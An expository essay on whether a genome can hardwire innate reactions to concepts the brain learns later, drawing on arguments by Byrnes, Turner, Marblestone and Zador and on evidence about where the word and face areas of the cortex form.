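# Why a genome cannot directly encode a reference to a concept the brain learns later

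## The question and the parts of the brain it concerns

Humans, like other animals, have reactions they never have to learn, such as flinching, getting hungry or blushing. But much of what triggers these reactions in adults depends on concepts they did have to learn. For example, a scientist presenting her results might blush when a colleague she admires notices a mistake in them. Nobody taught her to widen the blood vessels in her face, and she could not do it on purpose. But she learned the concept "colleague" years after birth, and her distant ancestors had no use for it.

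It is not obvious how a learned concept, such as "colleague", sets off an unlearned reaction, such as blushing. The simplest explanation is that the genome connects the two in advance. A few writers on the brain and AI have argued that it can't, because which neurons will represent the concept, and in what pattern they will fire, isn't determined until the person learns it. Adam Marblestone, a researcher who works across neuroscience and AI, describes a similar experience of his own in the magazine Asterisk, though his reaction was shame. He writes that he felt it even though the innate part of his brain contains nothing that represents "scientist" or "professional acquaintance".

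### Genes, cortex and training signals

Roughly speaking, a gene codes for a protein, and humans have about 20,000 genes. The mix of proteins a cell makes largely determines what type of cell it becomes. Proteins on the surface of growing nerve fibres, and others that drift through the tissue, guide the fibres to their targets. In effect, the genome specifies wiring rules, such as that fibres of one type grow towards a certain chemical and connect to cells that carry a certain marker. Such rules can connect the tongue to the same cluster of cells at the base of the brain in nearly every baby, but they do not assign a job to each of the billions of neurons in the cortex.

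The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. It takes in signals from the senses and finds patterns in them, then patterns among those patterns. Most recognition, understanding and planning depends on it. Beneath it lie two structures that appear to be evolutionarily older. The hypothalamus, a small region near the base of the brain, regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heart rate and many reflexes.

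Those lower structures also affect what the cortex learns, which is described here in terms from machine learning. A *reward* is a signal inside the brain that makes whatever led to it more likely to happen again, or less likely if the reward is negative. Food can cause a reward but is not itself the reward in this sense. *Reinforcement learning* is learning to act so as to get more reward. Some neurons that release the chemical dopamine have activity much like a reward-prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward the brain expected. A *teaching signal* carries more information than a reward because it specifies what a learning circuit's output should have been. For example, if a circuit is learning to predict a puff of air to the eye, the puff itself supplies the right answer a moment later.

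### A concept as a pattern of firing

A *learned concept* is a pattern of cortical activity, formed by experience, that stands for a kind of thing, person or situation. In a simplified model, a patch of cortex has neurons numbered 1 to 1,000, each of which either fires (1) or stays silent (0) at any moment. Suppose the concept "colleague" is active in the scientist's brain when neurons 12, 340 and 711 fire and neuron 45 does not. The concept's *address* is the set of neurons that carry it in this particular brain, {12, 45, 340, 711}. Its *code* is the pattern across them, 1, 0, 1, 1.

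The address and the code both matter because the same neurons can take part in several concepts. If 0, 1, 1, 0 across those four means "student", then a wire from neuron 340 will carry a signal for both colleagues and students. A detector needs the right inputs and the right rule for reading them. If *x* is the activity of the whole patch, *A* is the address and *c* is the code, then the detector is a function *D*, where *D*(*x*) = 1 if the activity at *A* equals *c*, and *D*(*x*) = 0 otherwise. In her brother's cortex, *A* might be {88, 203, 640, 975}, with a different *c*. Real neurons fire at graded rates, many more of them take part, and a real code has to tolerate noise, but none of this makes it easier to write down *A* and *c* before either exists.

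Concepts are also linked by predictions. In *My computational framework for the brain*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the example that "is a bird" makes "is flying" moderately likely, and vice versa. The scientist's concept "colleague" is similarly linked to predictions about who will be in the building on Monday and whose opinion will count when she next applies for a job. The *world-model* is the whole set of concepts and the predictions that link them.

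### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to which parts learn from scratch, meaning that they start with no useful content and get all of it from a learning algorithm. He describes this division in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series that he published in 2022 and still revises. His *Learning Subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The genome supplies its learning algorithms and large-scale layout, but its adjustable settings (probably the strengths of the connections between neurons) begin at random, so its first outputs might make the animal twitch but do it no good.

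The *Steering Subsystem* is the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares its contents to what programmers call business logic, such as the part of a tax program that attaches a particular form if the customer lives in Texas. If the body is cold, the subsystem raises goosebumps. If the body is short of food, the subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain. It does this through *innate circuits*, whose connections and function come mainly from the genome. Some of these circuits act without help from the cortex. For example, mice apparently have a bird-detecting circuit in the brainstem that connects directly to a circuit for running away.

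The name "steering" refers to the signals that the Steering Subsystem sends up to the Learning Subsystem. A single game-playing algorithm can become strong at chess or at Go, depending on which game supplies the rewards. Similarly, Byrnes argues, a squirrel's cortex and a human cortex may run roughly similar algorithms but end up with very different skills because different innate circuits reward them. To issue a reward at the right moment, the Steering Subsystem needs some information about what is going on, and it has its own senses to provide it. For vision, it has the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives input from the eyes separately from the visual cortex. But the superior colliculus has no direct access to the world-model. Innate circuits can respond to a shape or a taste, whereas the concepts of debt, popularity and soy sauce are patterns in the cortex. Any account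 in which an innate circuit responds to one of these concepts has to explain how information about it reaches the circuit.

Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and instinctive parts resembles the "triune brain" theory of the 1960s and 1970s, which described a reptilian core under a mammalian layer under a rational one. He admits the resemblance but rejects the older theory. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three supposed layers, so he thinks the learning and instinctive parts were both there from the start and evolved together.

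The two-subsystem picture is a hypothesis, and Byrnes has revised the division at least once. *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020) listed the amygdala among the structures that train the cortex, but he later moved it to the learning side. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it far from validated in its details and adds that the steering regions also rewire themselves to some extent, though much less than the cortex. He also cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the hypothesis reasonably well, since a region full of special-purpose circuits should need more cell types than one that runs a single general learning procedure. It is weaker evidence on whether the cortex starts out empty, which is the part of the hypothesis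 that matters most here. *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, by Ellis and Solms, makes a related claim that many psychologists would dispute, arguing on developmental and genetic grounds that the neocortex can contain no innate cognitive modules.

### Shaping a concept and detecting it

The genome influences every concept an adult has, because it builds the eyes, the cortex and the learning algorithm, and sets what the infant finds rewarding. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, accepts this in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). But he denies that the genome can specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about a concept such as death.

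Turner compares the genome to engineers training an artificial neural network. The engineers choose the training algorithm and the data, and in that sense they determine whatever concept of "tree" the network acquires. But they cannot write a program, before training starts, that will later inspect the network's internal activity and report how many trees it represents, because they do not know where in the network the concept will end up or how the network will encode it. Turner thinks the genome is in the same position with respect to "death", "my family" or "this person ranks above me". However, the cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, so he sees no difficulty in a hardwired detector for cute faces that connects to those cells and triggers a reward.

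An innate circuit that responds to any pair of eyes fixed on its owner would fail the condition "when, and only when". It would respond when the colleague looks up from the faulty slide, but also when a stranger stares on the bus. It would miss the case in which the scientist sits alone and reads an email from the colleague about the mistake. People do blush at such emails, even though they form much the same image on the retina as any other email.

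The distinction also limits what evidence from genetics can prove. If some people inherited a tendency to be more easily embarrassed in front of colleagues, that would show that genes shape the reaction, which they could do through hormone levels, the speed of learning, or the strength of the blush. It would not show that anybody inherits a circuit for detecting colleagues. The argument also allows an innate circuit to come to respond to a learned concept during a person's life. Byrnes thinks this happens all the time, through learned circuits that predict the innate reactions. His claim and Turner's concern a connection that is supposed to exist before the concept is learned.

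### Where the question came from

In 2016 Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording applied ideas from deep learning to the brain. Engineers train a deep network by adjusting it to reduce a *cost function*, a measure of how badly it is doing. As Marblestone now describes the proposal, evolution probably gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs for its way of life. The proposal leaves open what such a function could take as its input. Hunger can depend on the state of the blood, but no comparable measurement exists for a colleague's low opinion.

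The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander encountered the same difficulty in evolutionary psychology. He had been reading the philosopher Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*, on the theory that the brain builds its concepts by trying to predict its own sensory input, and he published a review of it in September 2017 (*Book Review*). *How Do We Get Breasts Out Of Bayes Theorem?* considers the claim that evolution has programmed men to like large breasts, and asks how that could work neurologically. If infants learn even object permanence from experience, then "breast" is a high-level category that forms late, and genes would somehow have to target it. One could imagine a connection from the neurons for "breast" to the part of the hypothalamus that handles sexual attraction, but it is unclear whether "breast" has a specific set of neurons, or how those neurons and no others would come to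 express the necessary gene.

Alexander also worried that the genome has too little room, since most of its 20,000 genes are needed for the ordinary upkeep of cells. This objection looks weaker than the problem of finding the right neurons, which more storage would not solve. A commenter under the post calculated that three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 700 megabytes, and even the one or two percent of this that codes for proteins would hold a fair number of pictures. Alexander presented the post as an expression of confusion and conceded that animals clearly have instincts. He drew only a rule of thumb from it, which was to be very suspicious of any theory in which genes adjust concepts that have already formed, unless there was a strong evolutionary reason for them to do so.

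Byrnes began studying artificial general intelligence safety in 2019, according to *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*. If engineers ever build an AI that learns as the cortex does, they will have to give it motives, and the brain is the only working example of how that can be done. In 2020, he wrote in *Inner alignment in the brain* that no innate instinct can refer straightforwardly to a concept X, because "X's neurons are not at predetermined locations". *My computational framework for the brain* gives the example of a gambler who has just lost a large bet and cannot repay a loan shark. The hypothalamus and brainstem ought to respond with a strong negative reward, but they have no concept of a bet, a debt or a loan shark. Byrnes remarked there that he had found nobody in the literature who treated this as a problem to solve, though Marblestone points to a 2012 paper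 by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman on how an infant could get from simple innate visual cues to the concept of a hand. By 2022 Byrnes was calling the difficulty a "symbol grounding problem", a term he took from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, and he gave it a chapter of his series, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*.

Turner's post followed in July 2022, with an acknowledgement to Byrnes, and put the claim in its most general form. He began with a 4% chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of mental event, went up to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and came down to 3% that August after reading about an old dispute over whether chicks peck by instinct. One reader objected that the puzzle was confused. The control circuits were there before the cortex, this reader wrote, and the cortex learns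 partly by predicting them, so its concepts are tied to those circuits from the start. The reader's example was the way the body reacts to the thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon. Turner replied that he expected some of this to be going on, but knew of no evidence that it gives the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts.

The latest of these pieces, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, presents Byrnes's answer to readers who follow neither neuroscience nor AI safety. Marblestone estimates that a serious test would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

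## The argument, premise by premise

The claim that no inherited wire can point at a learned concept rests on a short argument. Neither Byrnes nor Turner numbers the steps, but both rely on something close to this:

1. An innate circuit reacts to a concept only if it receives a signal that tracks the concept, meaning one that changes when the concept becomes active.
2. For an inherited wire to carry such a signal, the genome must specify the concept's address and its code.
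3. Only experience settles the address and code of a learned concept.
4. Therefore, the genome cannot specify a wire that tracks a learned concept.
5. Therefore, any innate reaction to a learned concept needs an indirect route, which the brain completes during the person's life.

Steps 4 and 5 follow from premises 1 to 3, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of those premises or show that it holds only in a weaker form than the argument needs. Premise 3 is the boldest. It implies that identical twins who have both learned "colleague" will store the concept in different neurons, so a connection that reached it in one twin would reach something else in the other.

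### Where the objections apply

Premise 1 is close to a fact of physics, since a circuit in the hypothalamus can't respond to something that makes no difference to its inputs. Critics usually object that the circuit doesn't need to track the concept, because a cruder cue is enough. For example, a circuit that responds to whoever was around most in infancy will mostly respond to close relatives. This is plausible, but the cue is only a proxy for the concept, so it doesn't explain why a woman might be moved by a letter telling her that a man she has never met is her half-brother.

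Premise 2 assumes that the genome would have to pick out a concept by where its neurons are and how they fire. One reader of Turner's post suggested that it could use examples instead. The genome might store the equivalent of ten pictures of trees, and some mechanism in the mature brain would search for the neuron that responded most strongly to them. Turner replied that schemes like this look plausible until somebody tries them. A better reply might be that the search is an indirect route, because it makes the connection only after the person has learned the concept, as step 5 requires.

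Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. A nativist can deny that people learn the important concepts at all. Others can accept that people learn them but argue that they form in predictable places. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner considers a version of this argument in which edge detectors, shape detectors and the concept of a person settle at reliable positions relative to one another. He rejects it because the cortex of people born blind is organised so differently. A third possibility is that the concept forms around the existing connections of an innate cue.

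Byrnes concedes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that one could respond to the problem by rejecting the premise of learning from scratch, though he thinks that would be wrong. Turner says in a footnote that learning from scratch is sufficient for his conclusion but not necessary. A cortex could start with plenty of useful content and still store the concept "colleague" in a location that the genome does not determine.

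The objection that the cortex learns partly by predicting older control circuits is harder to match to a particular step. It seems consistent with steps 1 to 4, and the learning it describes could be the indirect route in step 5.

Accepting all five steps still leaves a lot to explain. Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, saying something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. The genome can't have wired the right neurons to the right circuit, because he learned everything he knows about Rita, politics and grammar during his lifetime. An explanation that relies on a learning algorithm must also identify the signal that marks the correct connection. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) still presents this problem as what makes social instincts hard to explain. In an online version, he compares what the cortex learns to a huge number of unlabelled entries,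 such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". An innate circuit somehow has to react when the active entries happen to mean that someone finds you attractive.

### A readout that exists before the concept

Two small calculations show how little a wire laid down before learning could pick up if premise 3 held in its strongest form. They are the author's own illustrations of the argument, not measurements of any brain.

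If two hidden units (units between the input and the output) in an artificial network swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing connections, the network still computes the same function. Ten hidden units can therefore be arranged in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes. If one of the ten comes to respond to colleagues during training, each is equally likely to be that unit, provided they all started with random connections of the same kind and the learning rule treats them alike. A wire attached to unit 3 before training thus has a one in ten chance of being in the right place. If the concept is a pattern over three units that play different parts, three wires have a 1 in 720 chance of all being in the right places.

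Real concepts probably involve many neurons firing at graded rates, so the second calculation treats a concept as a direction. Let *x* be the list of activities of *n* neurons, and let *u* be a direction of length 1 in the same *n*-dimensional space, so that *u*·*x* measures how active the concept is. The inherited readout *w* is also a direction of length 1, and it sends the signal *w*·*x* to the innate circuit. If the neurons vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between *u*·*x* and *w*·*x* is *w*·*u*.

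Suppose *u* is equally likely to point in any direction. If we choose coordinates so that *w* lies along the first axis, then *w*·*u* is the first coordinate of *u*. The squares of the *n* coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so each averages 1/*n*. The typical (root-mean-square) correlation is therefore 1/√*n*.

For *n* = 1,000 this is about 0.03. The readout would account for about a thousandth of the variation in the concept's activity. It would be as likely to fall as to rise when the concept became active, so half of people would have the reaction backwards. Only about one person in 1,300 would have a correlation above 0.1. With a million neurons, the typical correlation drops to 0.001.

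Natural selection could not improve on this, even with what Turner's post calls "a lot of tries". If *u* is random, every possible *w* has an average correlation of zero with it. A mother whose readout happened to work well would pass it on to children whose concepts pointed in other directions.

This argument assumes randomness, which can't be entirely true of a real brain. The genome gives neurons different types, positions and inputs, and a visual concept is more likely to involve neurons that receive visual input. Suppose everybody's direction for a concept has a component of size *b* along some shared direction, and the rest is random. A readout along the shared direction will then have a correlation of *b* with the concept's direction in everybody, and natural selection can favour it. Even a *b* of 0.3 is more than nine times the typical correlation between random directions for 1,000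 neurons. A wire could also add up the activity of a whole patch of cortex, which might signal that the person is looking at a face, but not whose. How large *b* is for a concept like "colleague" is an empirical question.

Experience can also keep changing the direction after the concept has formed. A commenter on Byrnes's series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, pointed out that if learned representations keep changing, a fixed readout will slowly become less accurate. So even a person who happened to inherit an accurate wire might not benefit from it for long.

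### The separate argument from the size of the genome

Alexander's worry that the genome has too little room is a separate argument, though it often appears alongside this one. The genome's 3 billion base pairs hold at most about 6 billion bits, which must cover the whole body, while the brain has around 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. *Lost in translation* counts only one bit per synapse, and the genome still falls short by a factor of about 17,000.

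In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador finds a larger gap because he counts the information needed to specify where each connection goes. He calculates that picking one target out of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup> ≈ 37 bits, so 10<sup>14</sup> connections need 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. He describes the genome as at least six orders of magnitude too small, although dividing his figure by the genome's 6 billion bits gives a little over 600,000. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, puts the gap for the cortex alone at five to six orders of magnitude.

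Zador concludes that the genome of a mammal must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. Whatever evolution has built into the animal has to fit in the genome's limited space, a constraint called the *genomic bottleneck*. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* does have room for the full list, because the worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Its wiring is also much the same in every individual of an inbred strain. In larger brains, a short rule can specify many connections. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

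However, the genome can't point at "colleague" because at conception there is no address to store yet, not because of this shortage of space. If 37 bits are enough to name one neuron, the addresses of 1,000 neurons would take 37,000 bits, or less than five kilobytes. The genome could hold that many times over. Zador mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. A human with that much DNA could inherit many more wiring rules, but none of them would specify which neurons she would use for a concept she learned at the age of six.

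The two arguments are connected, because a genome large enough to specify every synapse at birth could start everyone off with the same cortex, and people with similar experiences might then form their concepts in similar places. A genome that sets only general rules may leave more to chance. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes a model in which the genome sets only the probabilities of different connection strengths between cell types, and each individual's wiring is a random draw from them. One genome therefore produces many different brains in this model, as premise 3 would lead us to expect. *Lost in translation* goes further, concluding from the shortage of bits that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everybody. This seems too quick, because a short rule can build the same large network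 every time. The conclusion also needs the assumption that real wiring is too irregular for short rules to produce.

### What can pass through the bottleneck

Zador's purpose is nearly the opposite of Byrnes's. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. For example, deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. If he is right, complex abilities must fit through the bottleneck, and Shuvaev and colleagues tested how far such abilities could be compressed without being lost.

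The researchers used a small neural network as the "genome" and a much larger one as the "brain". Each neuron in the large network has a binary label whose digits stand for the presence or absence of molecular tags. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. To find a good genome, the researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle (500 times for handwritten digits). They then measured how well the rebuilt network did before any further training.

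| Task | Compression | Performance before training | Performance of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | Close to the trained score | – |
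| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | – |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers are enough to build a network with 636,010 parameters that can already recognize digits. When the researchers shuffled the same connection strengths into different places, the network's accuracy fell to chance. Similarly, the later paper *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated through a bottleneck were more robust to disturbance and much easier to compress than networks trained directly on the same two tasks.

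These results make it hard to argue that the genome is too small to contain a concept detector. The digit network has one output unit for each digit, and the right one usually responds before any training. But the results don't test whether a genome could find the address of a learned concept, because the same genome produces both the hidden units and the connections that read them. The paper numbers its hidden units from 1 to 800 and notes that their order doesn't matter. The number of possible orders has 1,977 digits (again the author's own arithmetic), and any order would work as long as the output connections match it. If the network later learned a new category from experience, the genome would contain no matching connection for it.

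The results on new tasks fit this fairly well. A network built to read digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a network with random connections. When the photograph network had to learn house numbers, its first two layers, which detect simple visual features, sped up learning, but its last two layers slowed it down. We would expect this if simple sensory features are more worth inheriting than later categories, although a few collections of images are weak evidence about brains. The method also feeds what the large network learns back into the genome, which the researchers acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

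### How much Turner claims

Turner applies the argument to many kinds of thought. He infers that the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about their family, their goals, seeking power, cheating on a partner or tampering with their own reward signals. He says the same about detecting when someone believes that another person is scamming them or has higher status, notices a sunk cost, or faces a decision that involves probabilities. He also includes the difference between reality and fiction, and a change in one's basic picture of the world, such as learning that animals are made of cells.

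The argument matters more for some of these than for others. People react strongly to family and to status, so if there is no innate detector, something else must explain the reaction. The sunk-cost fallacy may not need a detector, since it could be a side effect of how the brain learns and plans. Turner reaches roughly this conclusion. He thinks the genome specifies fairly simple things, such as the brain's learning architecture, its general learning systems and settings that vary by region, and that values and biases develop from these.

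He makes an exception for direct sensory input, such as the sight of a cute face. This is consistent with the numbered argument because premise 3 is false of the cells that carry signals out of the retina. The exception covers seeing a baby's face, but not thinking about a baby asleep in the next room.

Turner never claimed certainty, as his estimates of 4%, 8% and then 3% show. A 1950s dispute about chicks between the psychologist Daniel Lehrman and the ethologist Konrad Lorenz helped bring the figure down. Lorenz regarded pecking in chicks as innate, but Lehrman cited Kuo's research, which traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman's main point was that calling a behaviour innate doesn't help explain how it develops. It is unclear why this argument should make a status detector in particular less likely, since it applies equally to the face detector that Turner accepts.

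Even given the 3% figure, the post's title sounds more certain than Turner was. One reader complained that words like "inaccessible" and "intractable" were likely to mislead, because people could disagree about whether a method is roundabout or counts as direct specification. Turner replied that he had considered writing "seem inaccessible" in the title but decided to state what he believed. He also pointed to his strict definition of a detector. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of a theory that Turner helped develop, agreed that innate drives must be much simpler than what adults end up wanting. But they quoted Turner's claim about the fear of death and wrote, "I'm not sure I would have said it that way."

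The complaint about wording also applies to some extent to the numbered argument. The "cannot" in step 4 follows only if the genome has no influence on where a concept forms or how it is encoded. If it has some influence, as in the example where *b* is 0.3, an inherited wire could carry a weak signal. A safer version of step 4 would be that the genome cannot specify a wire that tracks a learned concept well.

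## How far the place and code of a concept can be predicted

If everyone's concept of "colleague" formed in roughly the same patch of cortex, an inherited connection from that patch could carry at least a weak signal about colleagues. Evolution might have worked around the problem by having the genome influence where a concept forms, then grow a connection from there to an innate circuit.

Nobody has measured how much one person's concept of a colleague has in common with another's. But neuroscientists know a fair amount about where the brain handles faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and about what happens to these areas in animals and people with unusual experiences. Premise 3, that only experience determines the address and code of a learned concept, is too strong for regions and patches of cortex but much more plausible for individual neurons.

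### Regions

The large-scale layout of the cortex is similar in almost everyone. Visual signals arrive at the back of the cortex and auditory signals at the sides. Makin and Krakauer (2023) point out in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the map of the body in the regions for touch and movement takes shape largely before birth.

The genome could produce this layout by giving each region its own machinery for sight or sound, or by building similar machinery everywhere and controlling which signals arrive where. The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by sending signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, in which the surgeon damages one of the eye's usual targets in the midbrain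 and cuts the fibres that carry sound to the thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grow into the vacant auditory part of the thalamus, which passes their signals to the auditory cortex.

In the adult ferrets, the auditory cortex had patches of neurons that preferred edges at particular angles, as the visual cortex does. Its internal connections also came to resemble those of the visual cortex, although nobody had operated on the cortex itself. In 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could see with their auditory cortex. They rewired one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could identify lights through the rewired pathway, even after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on that side. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped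 detecting those lights but still responded to sounds.

An inherited wire from the auditory cortex would therefore have carried information about lights in these animals. This matters less for the workaround than it might seem, because no ferret grows up like this in nature. What a region comes to represent depends on its inputs, but the genome normally controls them, so natural selection could still favor wiring that requires the auditory cortex to handle sound.

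Makin and Krakauer think people have overinterpreted the ferret results. Detecting a light is a simple task that doesn't require neurons tuned to the angles of edges, and the two primary sensory areas have similar circuits to begin with. They suspect that both areas perform much the same operations on whatever signals arrive, and leave open whether the prefrontal cortex could have done the same. More broadly, they claim that a piece of cortex can never take on just any job, even in infancy.

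Their evidence from deaf cats supports this. In hearing cats, one of the higher auditory areas helps to locate sounds. Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating things at the far edge of their vision, but they lost this advantage when researchers switched the area off by cooling it. The area seems to have kept its function of locating things and changed only the sense it used. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not significantly affect the cats' vision.

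The location of language varies more. Turner is right that even the broad area differs between people, since most rely mainly on the left hemisphere but some use both or mainly the right. After a stroke on the left side around birth, children can come to process language in the matching areas on the right. Makin and Krakauer explain that these areas already play some part in language in healthy people. A wire to "the language area" would therefore have two possible targets, in mirror-image places, which is a much smaller problem than searching the whole cortex.

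### A patch for words

Writing is only a few thousand years old, so there has been little time for any cortex to evolve specifically for reading. Yet nearly everyone who can read has a *visual word form area*, a small patch on the underside of the left hemisphere. It responds more strongly to written words than to faces, strings of digits or scripts the person can't read.

Researchers at MIT, including the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, tried to predict, before children learned to read, where this word area would form. They scanned children at age 5 and again at age 8 with functional MRI, which detects changes in the blood that accompany neural activity. At 8, 29 of 31 children had both a word area and a nearby patch that responded more strongly to faces. Fourteen of these children had been scanned at 5, when they could not read. At that age, their future word area did not respond more strongly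 to letters than to faces or made-up letters, although the face patch already responded more strongly to faces. Eight other children could already read at 5, and their scans did show a stronger response to letters, so the method was able to detect one.

Eleven of the non-readers also had a different kind of usable scan from age 5, which traced the fibre bundles between parts of the brain. The researchers trained a model to predict, from the connections of each small cube of tissue at age 5, how strongly that cube would respond to words at age 8. They then tested the model on a child whose data it had not seen. On average, the predicted word area lay 1.3 millimetres from the real one, and the two overlapped by 64%. The word areas found in two halves of the same child's scanning data from age 8 overlapped by 87%, so the prediction was good but some way short of what better information could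 have achieved.

The future word area already had stronger links than the face patch to parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes. This suggests that the word area forms where visual signals can easily reach the language network. The explanation fits the case of a person born without the left superior temporal lobe, who reads normally but has no word area on either side. Neuroscience News' *Humans Are Born With Brains ‘Prewired’ to See Words* covers a follow-up study from 2020, whose title calls the connections innate. The headline overstates the finding, because a link to the language network is not yet a preference for words, and the 5-year-olds who couldn't read showed no such preference.

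These results are a serious problem for the strongest version of premise 3. The genome can indirectly fix the place of a learned category to within a couple of millimetres, even if none of the person's distant ancestors encountered that category. It probably does this by laying down connections that served other purposes. But the category here is written words in general, so a wire from the patch would respond to "colleague" and "collage" alike.

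### A patch for faces

Faces, unlike writing, have been around long enough for natural selection to shape how the brain responds to them. Heather Kosakowski and colleagues, in *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway of infants* (2022), scanned infants aged two to nine months while they looked at pictures of faces, bodies, scenes and objects. They found selective responses to faces, bodies and scenes in the same places as in adults. Infants this young have had little time to learn, but even a two-month-old has seen many faces, and newborns' preference for face-like patterns may increase the number.

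To test whether the face patches need this experience, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaque monkeys without letting them see a face. Their caretakers wore welders' masks, played with them several times a day, and gave them toys and furry surrogates that moved. The monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them.

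The researchers compared the face-deprived monkeys with four that had grown up seeing faces. Ordinary monkeys have robust face patches in standard places by the age of 200 days, and those in the comparison group consistently showed four or five. In the deprived monkeys, selectivity for faces was weak, inconsistent or absent, both in those places and elsewhere. Their patches for hands, bodies and scenes were roughly in the usual places, and their map of the visual field was normal. The tissue that responded more to hands than to objects averaged 311 cubic millimetres in the deprived monkeys and 202 in the others.

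In the face-deprived monkeys, regions that normally contain face patches still responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects. An inherited connection from these regions to an innate circuit would therefore have carried a stronger signal for hands than for faces. So, at least in macaques, the genome can determine where a face patch would form without guaranteeing that one will.

The experiment can't show by itself that the patches were absent at birth. Arcaro and colleagues say that experience is necessary for the "formation, or maintenance" of face patches, so the monkeys may have been born with rudimentary patches that later disappeared. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (2017), Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues scanned normally raised macaques from one month to two years of age and saw the preference for faces emerge during that time. This makes rudimentary patches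 at birth less likely, though an innate bias could have been too weak for the scanner to detect.

Arcaro and colleagues suggest that face patches could form in standard places without an innate template for a face. Newborn macaques already have a map of the visual field throughout their visual system. Monkeys tend to look directly at faces, so faces fall in the centre of the visual field, whereas scenes extend into the periphery. Neurons that receive signals from the centre therefore get the most input from faces. On this account, an inherited map and a habit of looking are enough to give everybody's face-related activity a shared component, the *b* of the earlier calculation.

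### Turner's argument from blindness

Turner considers this kind of workaround in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. If the concept of a person reliably formed in the same place in the brain, the genome could specify a circuit that checks that place and, for example, issues a reward when someone thinks about other people.

But Turner argues that because people born blind develop very different functional areas, the circuit would read from the wrong place in their brains, and they would lose whatever it contributes to caring about others. Blind people do care about others, so he concludes that the circuit either isn't an important cause of caring or, as he thinks more likely, doesn't exist.

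Some of the best evidence on how much blind people's brains differ comes from touch. Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, scanned the brains of 15 sighted people and 15 people blind from birth while they handled 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes. In both groups, touching faces produced extra activity in the *fusiform face area*, a patch of the brain that responds more to faces than to other things when sighted people look at them. The response was about as strong in blind participants as in sighted participants using only touch.

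The team also tested explanations of why the patch forms where it does. The patch showed no preference for curved shapes when blind participants handled spheres, eggs and cubes, which counts against the idea that such a preference explains its location. Seeing faces in the centre of gaze cannot explain the location in people who have never seen anything, which is a difficulty for the account that Arcaro and colleagues gave of monkeys. The patch's position depended on its pattern of connectivity, measured here by how closely its activity rises and falls with activity elsewhere. MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* reports that a model trained on sighted people could accurately predict where the patch would be in blind people, and that the reverse also worked.

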